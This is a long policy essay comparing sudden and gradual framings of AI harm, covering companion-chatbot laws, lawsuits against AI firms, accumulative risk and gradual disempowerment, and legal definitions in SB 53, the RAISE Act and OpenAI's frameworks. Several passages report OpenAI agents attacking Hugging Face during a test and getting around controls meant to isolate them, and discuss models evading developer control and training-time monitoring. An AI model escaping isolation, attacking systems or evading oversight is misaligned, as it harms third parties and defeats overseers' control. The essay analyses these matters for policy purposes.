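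Bernstein also argues that many proposed "bans" are really recalls. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would keep minors away from chatbots that simulate human relationships. Companies could still offer minors other chatbots, and could bring back a companion chatbot once they had made it safe. She compares this with drug approval, where the FDA sends back more than a third of applications for further work and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed.

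The comparison to a recall suits a missing safeguard, which a company can add and test fairly quickly, better than it suits harm to children's social development. Showing that a chatbot leaves social development unharmed could take years, and some children would have to use the chatbot in the meantime. The GUARD Act also targets simulated companionship itself, so a company could bring back a companion chatbot only by removing the companionship. For these products, what Bernstein calls a recall might last as long as a ban.

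Regulators would also have to decide which products to cover. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that policymakers cannot meaningfully separate "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post, reports that experts at a World Health Organization workshop similarly recommended that governments address all generative AI, not only mental health tools. If this is right, prior approval for companions would soon have to cover most chatbots.

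The laws that states have passed are milder. Oduro (2026) explains in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* that California and New York require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to direct people with suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. Even these rules may go further than the evidence supports. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, but Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, and her colleague Linnea Laestadius warned that too little research supports repeated reminders (The State News, 2026). Other campaigners think legislators are far too cautious. One contributor to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called a federal ban on immersive companions for minors "the starting point, not the ceiling".

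### The comparison with tobacco lawsuits

Families and state officials have gone to court. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares their cases with those that almost every US state brought against the tobacco industry in the 1990s. The settlements cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how it sold cigarettes.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, at age 14, after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and the lawsuit brought companion chatbots to wide public attention. Character.AI has since settled, so there was no verdict on whether its product was defective.

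On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its lawyers allege that ChatGPT is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to kill themselves. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars. OpenAI already faced more than 20 other lawsuits. In September, with the Florida case still undecided, Calvert (2026) predicted in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that it would serve as a model for other plaintiffs and show legislators what to prohibit, whether or not the state won.

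The plaintiffs have some legal advantages over people who sue social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. But a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, and courts have rejected the Section 230 defence in chatbot cases, according to Stan. Bernstein adds that courts have so far declined to treat a companion's output as protected speech. Social media companies can also lose over design, however. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through defective product design, which supports, at least in one case, the claim that design causes harm.

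Chatbot lawsuits also differ from tobacco lawsuits in the evidence available. Nobody recorded what each cigarette did to a smoker, so the case against tobacco relied heavily on statistics. A chatbot company may have a log of every message, and a court can read what the chatbot wrote in the hours before a death. The log cannot show whether the person would have died anyway. It is even less useful for loneliness or lost social skills, which have no final conversation to examine. Lawsuits are therefore best suited to the most sudden harms. Plaintiffs seeking compensation for slower harms would need population studies, as in the tobacco cases.

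### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expanded their 2023 objections into a general view of AI in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can stay in control of it through much the same kinds of institutions that have governed earlier technologies. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

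Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model only begins a long process, in which companies have to build useful products with it and customers then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories and retrained their staff. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to make organisations demand proof of reliability before they give AI more responsibility.

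If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, governments have time to learn, and the most important risks are mostly slow ones. Their examples include discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality and the erosion of trust. They do not rule out a catastrophe, but they consider the case for one speculative and object to drastic policies that depend on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call one such group of policies nonproliferation: limiting who may build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences. They doubt that governments could enforce the limits for long as costs fell and knowledge spread. Limits would also make everyone dependent on a few companies, so a single flaw could cause trouble everywhere at once. They prefer resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. Under this approach, governments would collect reports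 of incidents, protect whistleblowers, pay for research and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. To stop scam emails, for example, they would put more effort into the filters that catch scams than into restricting the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster.

Bernstein shares Narayanan and Kapoor's interest in slow harm and product safety, but she wants much more regulation. She would keep a new companion chatbot off the market until its maker had shown that it was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the burden on governments to justify restrictions, partly because restrictions can delay a technology's benefits. Someone could accept both her rules for children's companions and their view of AI in general, since the two proposals differ in scope. The conflict is sharper over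 general-purpose chatbots for adults, because requiring approval for those would slow down a technology whose benefits Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help spread.

The theory of slow adoption also fits companion chatbots poorly. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a child needs only a phone to start using a chatbot, and most American 13-year-olds had tried one within four years of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that trying a chatbot is different from relying on one, and that only heavy use is likely to do lasting damage. Even so, resilience offers less protection here than against scams, because a bank can refund a customer and improve its filters, but a teenager cannot get back a year of missed friendships.

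### Too much regulation, or too late

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that Bernstein's side wants too much. Alex Ambrose, who works there, warns policymakers against "moral panic" and argues that every new technology sets off a rush to protect children. She opposes bans for all minors, age checks for all users, warning labels and time limits, and rejects the idea that chatbots are addictive. ITIF's earlier article *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argued that a ban would deprive young people of round-the-clock support and a place to practise social skills.

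But Ambrose sees a clear need for rules after recent child suicides and violent shootings, and she supports standards for how chatbots handle suicidal thoughts. Her main alternative is a "child flag" that a parent would set once on a child's phone or tablet. Apps would have to check for it and block underage users from age-restricted content. Parents would make most of the remaining decisions. Bernstein replies that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them. She also cites early research suggesting that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the practice they need.

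Anyone who supports a ban merely because a technology is new can fairly be accused of panic. But that accusation can't prove that a particular worry is mistaken, because people have also raised alarms about products that turned out to be deadly. Ambrose's objections are more persuasive when she discusses the drawbacks of particular measures, such as age checks that would require adults to hand over personal information.

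People who see AI as an emergency have the opposite complaint, that step-by-step rules will come too late. The slow pace of the courts supports them. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, and the first jury verdict on social media addiction came more than two decades after Facebook began. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a rule based on last year's evidence may apply to products that nobody uses any more.

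Bernstein designed her framework partly to avoid this delay. A regulator would monitor a chatbot for as long as people used it, and could withdraw it before safety tests were done. She argues that every month without action makes every user a test subject. Her method works best when a company runs the chatbot on its own computers. Nobody can easily recall a model that people have copied onto their laptops, the same problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised against the pause in 2023. A recall would also do nothing about an accident inside a company before release.

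Narayanan and Kapoor instead answer that slow adoption gives governments time even if the models improve quickly. This is reasonable for harm that depends on hospitals, employers and schools choosing to use AI, but much weaker for harm that needs no such choice. Hugging Face, for example, did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack it. The essay's remedy would be stronger defences, but whether those could keep up depends on how fast the attackers improve, which is the question that divides the two from the emergency camp.

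### "Public health emergency"

Some people who describe AI harm as gradual have also begun to call it an emergency. Bernstein's 2026 paper ends by calling loneliness a public health emergency that AI companions contribute to. An earlier Brookings article, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight*, referred to "a growing health crisis requiring urgent intervention".

The phrase came up again at a conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026, which the organisers described in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026). Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. "We are in a public health emergency," said Dalia Hashad of the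 Future of Life Institute, as quoted by SmarterArticles. The institute, a partner in the conference, also published the 2023 pause letter, so it now uses the language of emergency for both sudden and slow harm.

The participants' plans were less urgent than that language. They agreed on seven areas for research, including suicidal crises, dependence on chatbots and child development, and promised to keep a shared review of the evidence up to date. Psychologists would also work with policy and legal groups on safety tests. Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, urged them to move research and policy forward together, and faster than anyone had managed with social media.

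## The case that slow damage can end in catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh says she thinks that the harms that worry Timnit Gebru, the critic of the pause letter, could combine until civilisation collapses for good. Many people on both sides of the argument assume that only a sudden AI disaster could be final. Kasirzadeh rejects this division between sudden and slow harms, and gives as an example of it a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about extinction were different from Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

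### Two routes to collapse

An existential catastrophe kills everyone or leaves humanity in irreversible decline. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. Decisive risk is the possibility of a single abrupt event on that scale. The standard example is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse.

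Decisive and accumulative catastrophes may both look sudden at the end. A decisive catastrophe needs one system powerful enough to cause it alone, while an accumulative one could come from many ordinary systems with different owners. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where no single emission does noticeable harm. She explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040.

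| Stage | What happens | In the 2040 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | AI does limited damage in one area | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs; criminals hack fridges and other household devices |
| Spread | The damage passes through connected systems | Attackers use networks of hacked devices against power grids and communications |
| Amplification | Problems make each other worse | Fake media destroy trust, people under surveillance censor themselves, and trading software exaggerates market swings |
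| Threshold | Society can no longer absorb another shock | Markets are fragile, and people are too divided and distrustful to restore order |
| Trigger | One more shock starts the collapse | A cyber attack cuts power on three continents; markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars |

In her general account, even a modest shock could set off the collapse, but the attack in her scenario would be an emergency for any society. The scenario therefore supports her hypothesis only if a society without the earlier damage would recover from the same attack. This is plausible but hard to establish. Americans recovered within days from the huge blackout of 2003, but it affected only part of one continent.

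One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risk, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and joint emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers that affect many banks at once. She argues that specialists in discrimination, security and extinction now use separate frameworks, so problems can build up in the gaps between them. The UK's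 2026 risk register, which links chronic risks to acute ones, is a small step toward this approach.

### When institutions stop needing people

Everyone would notice the collapse that ends the 2040 scenario, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human influence that people might not notice until it was too late to reverse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People can steer these institutions openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. People also have influence because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI could do the work of these people more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken.

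In the US, workers' pay has made up around 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. But a company that replaced its staff with AI would gain an advantage, and its competitors would have to do the same or risk failing. As people earned less, companies would have less reason to make things for them.

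A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. It would also be harder to resist, because automated weapons might not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers can. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem in culture. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, which limited the damage. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, that limit would disappear.

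This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A hospital automates its billing, a ministry drafts its regulations with AI, and a student decides not to train as a translator. Each decision is reasonable, and most people may get richer for a while. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. A government that relied on wages as a warning sign would get no warning until late in the process.

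People often assume that another institution would solve the problem. Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, compares this to a shell game, because the hard part of the problem keeps being moved somewhere else. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not secure food or energy, and that humanity might die out.

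Paul Christiano had described a similar process in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He warned that AI would make it much easier to pursue goals people can measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than the things they actually want. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

### Why a pause or product rules would not be enough

A pause in training would not stop companies from replacing staff with the models they already had, and competition would push them to do so after the pause ended. A pause could still delay some of this replacement, because more capable models can replace more people, but governments would have to use the extra time to prepare.

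Rules for individual products have a different weakness. A hiring tool that treats every applicant fairly and a legal assistant that gives accurate advice would both pass their tests, even if thousands of such products together left people with little influence. Testers can also miss harm from a single product. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over months the chatbot might make it harder for her to consider any other explanation.

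Kulveit and colleagues would start by tracking human influence across society. Statisticians would measure AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital. They would also track how many major decisions companies leave to AI, how much popular content people still create, and how hard new laws are to understand. Comparing these figures is as important as collecting them, because a loss of economic power might later lead to a loss of political power.

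Governments could also limit their countries' dependence on AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue AI generates. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and a country that adopted them on its own might fall behind.

Other proposals would protect human roles directly. Governments could use the tax revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors, speed up democratic procedures, and require that people be able to understand any law or legal document that AI helps to write. Citizens might also have AI delegates to argue for their interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that much of the work comes after AI's release, in managing how it enters society and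 ensuring people can meet their basic needs. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could use past trends, risk assessments and constant monitoring to set a threshold for how much damage is too much. She leaves its value to later work and lists early warning signs among the open questions. Without either, her hypothesis is difficult to test. If society survives another decade of AI harm, a defender can say that the threshold is further off. Recovery from a crisis would not clearly count against the hypothesis either, because she expects some temporary recoveries.

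Governments have acted before without knowing exactly where dangerous tipping points lay. In the Paris Agreement, for example, they aimed to keep global warming well below 2°C. But they could measure temperature, and nobody has an equivalent measure for the damage AI does to society.

Researchers could still test some of what the hypothesis implies. If AI is wearing down society's ability to recover, then as AI use grows, shocks of similar size, such as cyber attacks on hospitals, should spread to more sectors and take longer to recover from. It would count against the hypothesis if recovery times stayed level or fell during several years of rapid growth in AI use, or if the harms stayed separate, for instance if places that lost many jobs to automation lost no more trust in government than similar places that did not. Neither result could rule out a threshold further ahead, but together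 they would give less reason to expect one.

Gradual disempowerment needs another test, because a society could recover quickly from shocks while its government cared less and less about its people. That test is whether states that need their citizens less also serve them worse. Several oil states suggest that they do, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. It is only a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people's work. Better evidence against the theory would be a country where AI did most of the work and voters could still overrule the AI companies.

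These comparisons would be hard to make well. Li and colleagues note that an isolated person who uses a chatbot may have turned to it because she was already isolated, and that an average can hide a group that is doing badly. They also warn that frequent use is not in itself evidence of harm, and cite research in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions. Researchers therefore have to specify which bad outcome they are looking for and follow people over time.

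### Whether people would respond in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both theories include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out the people who would fight back. He argues that new technology often provokes resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the EU protects workers more than the US does and China's government has tighter control over its companies.

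This is a fair criticism of the theories' emphasis, but it overstates what they omit. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and says the danger comes when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but think a government with AI surveillance might be able to stop it early. Resistance could also make things worse, as the riots do in the 2040 scenario. Jedlička himself expects serious conflict and warns against survivorship bias, since societies that corrected their course in the past may have been lucky.

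The speed of the response matters as much as its strength. American states have been quick to propose chatbot laws, but proposing a law is not evidence that harm has fallen. People will have more time to adjust if AI spreads as slowly as proponents of the "normal technology" view predict.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, doubts that gradual change would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that people who own shares would still have an income after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned. He also argues that the leaders of powerful states and companies would want to keep their power, and that well-aligned AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. He therefore guesses that two other dangers, misaligned AI and a few people ending up with most of the power, are each about ten times as likely as everyone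 losing power to well-aligned AI. But when he tried to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected.

Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority still bears the King's name, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed first. That example supports Davidson's view that powerful people would notice and resist, though it also suggests that resistance can fail.

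Most people would lose their influence whether it went to a small elite or to AI systems, but the remedies differ. Davidson suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. This would give people an income without a new payment from the state each year. Kulveit's point about ownership still applies, because the state would have to protect their investments.

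Davidson also thinks most of the work can wait, because if the problem develops gradually, people will understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help solve it. Kulveit replies in the follow-up essay that companies and governments will build that AI, and by then they will already depend less on ordinary people and have less reason to make it serve the public. Whether waiting is safe depends on how much power people would still have once they saw the problem. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in 2023 by striking when studios still needed them to write scripts. If the studios had already been able to do without them, the strike would have given the writers little leverage.

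## How far the framing decides the policy

Whether people see AI harm as sudden or slow does not settle which policy they support, though many assume that a sudden danger calls for a halt and a slow harm for gradual rules. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear a slow catastrophe, do mainly propose better statistics, taxes and human oversight, but Amodei fears a sudden one and rejects a general halt. Legislators break the pattern too. Some have tried to ban products because of slow harm, and others have responded to the threat of mass death by asking companies to file reports. The framing can still affect how a law defines the harm it covers.

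### Harm from a "single incident"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

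- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk and any death or injury that results from a loss of control. Sixty deaths could therefore have different legal consequences depending on how they happened.

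| How 60 people die | Does this fit the definition of catastrophic risk? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a hospital network without human oversight, and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes |
| A model makes 60 unrelated attacks on clinics over a year, and one patient dies each time | Probably not | Yes, if it had escaped control |
| Sixty users kill themselves over a year after long conversations with a chatbot | No | Probably not |

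The first two cases differ only in timing. Timing is also an obstacle to covering the suicides, and a second is that a harmful conversation is not clearly any of the three kinds of conduct listed. If legislators deleted the words "single incident", they would cover the attacks on clinics but probably not the suicides.

SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that 60 attacks by one faulty system were a single incident. That argument would have been easier under an earlier draft, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes as covering damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". But the draft also set the threshold at more than 100 people, so 60 deaths would not have met it even if a single attack had caused them all.

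New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same definition as SB 53, including the single-incident requirement. An earlier Senate draft defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, and didn't require a single incident. Under that wording, 120 deaths spread over a year might have counted. The draft also covered AI conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime if a person committed it, including aiding a crime. New York makes it a crime to intentionally help someone attempt suicide, so lawyers might have argued over whether the draft covered chatbots that did so.

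The same draft would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual independent audits. The final Act relies on published safety plans and reports instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York's rules became milder as its definition of harm became more acute, contrary to the common assumption.

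Governor Kathy Hochul's reasons had little to do with the speed of harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it closer to California's law. A single incident is also easier to identify than a pattern of deaths, which may appeal to drafters whether they think sudden or slow harm matters more.

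### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test

Companies also define harm in their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains which dangerous capabilities the company measures and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five conditions:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
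2. **Measurable.** Tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could include death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy existed.

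The fifth condition resembles a definition of acute harm, but because of the word "or" it also covers slow harm that nobody can repair. The framework also doesn't require the damage to come from one incident. Five thousand deaths in separate incidents could be severe enough, but 60 deaths in a single attack would not be. Gradual disempowerment might meet the fifth condition but would probably fail the second, because a test of one model cannot show what happens when thousands of companies replace their staff.

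OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in the 2025 version, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. The framework copies California's test of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but also lists "harmful manipulation", such as campaigns to influence elections. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

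The second document includes manipulation largely because of European law. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must be able to spread at scale, and it may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The EU's code of practice for these models names manipulation as one of four risks that companies should assess, so OpenAI now assesses it for European regulators after dropping a similar risk from its own list.

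California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has no threshold for mass casualties either. Since January 2026, a single person injured by a company's violation of the law has been able to sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. California has therefore written both framings into law, in separate statutes. The 60 suicides that fall outside SB 53 could lead to 60 lawsuits under SB 243 if violations of that law by the company contributed to the deaths.

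### Bans for slow harm

In January 2026 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, proposed a four-year ban on making or selling toys with AI chatbots for children under 18. He said a pause would give the state time to write safety rules. The ban would be a moratorium in the strict sense, yet much of the worry was about what years of conversation with a toy might do to a child. Sudden failures also played a part. In late 2025 the PIRG Education Fund, a US consumer group, found a talking teddy bear that discussed sex and explained how to light matches.

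Australia has gone further with social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram and TikTok have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese justified the limit by saying that social media was harming children, meaning mainly its gradual effects on their mental health and development. More than 140 academics and experts had signed an open letter calling the policy too blunt. The policy is a weaker counterexample than Padilla's bill because, although it amounts to a ban for children under 16, it is an age limit for the country as a whole, and age limits are a common form of incremental regulation.

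Local governments have paused new data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. In August 2025 the city council of St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a proposed site near the city's drinking-water wells. That December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, citing electricity bills, water use and emissions. In February 2026 New York legislators proposed a pause of at least three years so that the state could study the effects and write rules. All these harms would build up over years of operation.

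A data-centre moratorium can also attract people who have other reasons for slowing AI. Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up, and nine months later he demanded an immediate halt to advanced AI development. If Congress stopped construction to protect water supplies, it would also limit the computing power available to frontier companies. Supporters might therefore agree on the moratorium while disagreeing about whether the main danger is sudden or slow.

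The same slow harm can also lead to much milder proposals than the GUARD Act. The CHATBOT Act, which two US senators introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications, according to Ambrose. It would leave parents to decide whether their children use companion chatbots, which the GUARD Act would take away from minors.

### Reports and audits for sudden danger

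Before California passed SB 53, it considered a stricter bill on sudden dangers, SB 1047. That bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. Legislators had much the same disasters in mind for both bills, including weapons of mass destruction and large cyber attacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

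Governor Newsom then commissioned an expert review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) accepted that powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but said that experts disagreed about the probability. It recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release, since even a perfectly designed safety policy could not prevent every serious failure. It also argued that governments should use predictions and simulations as evidence instead of waiting for harm to occur.

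SB 53 follows much of this advice. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York shortens the first deadline to 72 hours and keeps the second. Legislators in both states said timely reports would help officials monitor emerging dangers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future rules "without freezing a technology" that many people consider important to science and the economy.

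Both laws also provide for regular revision, so the regulation is incremental even though legislators describe the danger as sudden and catastrophic. Starting in January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. New York's regulator must publish annual reports starting in 2028, including any changes it recommends. Another New York State Senate bill, titled *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the regulator to set minimum standards for companies' safety plans by July 2028.

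The definition of a reportable incident affects how much officials can learn. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and got around controls meant to isolate them. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. The earlier New York draft would have covered the attack more clearly, because it included critical failures of technical controls and behaviour that no user had requested, as long as they showed an increased risk of critical harm.

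OpenAI's 2025 framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a tracked capability, the company will stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached that level for cyber attacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company also paused its largest training run and said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

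The pause on Astra was short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections and a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI made a more lasting change by requiring monitoring when it trains its most capable models. Software checks every token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

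OpenAI later urged governments to act quickly too, but it proposed a mostly gradual approach. Governments would adopt safeguards that already have broad support, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves, while working with companies to pace frontier AI development. The White House accord also relies heavily on checks by insiders and outside auditors. The same fear of sudden disaster has therefore led to support for disclosure, audits, pacing and temporary halts, sometimes from the same company.

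### Who is exposed, and where officials can stop it

*Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's guide for legislators, distinguishes rules that prevent harm from rules that respond to it. Licences and tests before release prevent harm, while incident reports mainly help with the response. The institute thinks speed matters because a remedy may come too late in a fast-moving cyber attack. But it separately considers whether the damage can be reversed. Compensation may therefore be enough for a sudden fraud, while prevention may make sense for slow but lasting harm to a child's development.

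The institute also considers who bears the harm when prevention fails. Victims can go to court only after they have been harmed, which is little use to people who cannot afford a lawyer or whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Many chronic harms fall on such people. For these harms, a rule before release may be fairer than liability afterwards, although the usual chronic framing would suggest waiting for evidence.

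These considerations help explain why slow harms sometimes lead to bans, but the cases also differ in practical ways.

| Proposed or actual halt | Who is exposed | What could replace the activity | Where officials can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot toys in California | Children | Toys without chatbots | Manufacturers and shops |
| Social media accounts in Australia | Children under 16 | Messaging apps, or sites that need no account | Platforms that open the accounts |
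| New data centres | Nearby residents and electricity customers | Data centres elsewhere | Planning offices and the power grid |
| Training of frontier models worldwide | Potentially everyone | Existing models, but with fewer new benefits | A few companies, chip suppliers and data centres, in several countries |

Chatbot toys and general-purpose chatbots could both harm users gradually, but banning general-purpose chatbots would disrupt people's lives much more. Adults readily accept limits on what children may buy, and a ban on chatbot toys would not affect adults' own products. Parents could also buy another toy. A ban on general-purpose chatbots would take away a tool that many adults use at work, and a person who relied on one for emotional support might have no equally available substitute.

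The choice of policy also depends on who controls the activity. St Charles could halt a data centre because the city controls building permission, but it has no comparable power over the model a company might have trained there. The developer could build elsewhere, so the residents could protect their water without doing much to slow AI. A worldwide training halt would have to cover every suitable site, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors and an international treaty.

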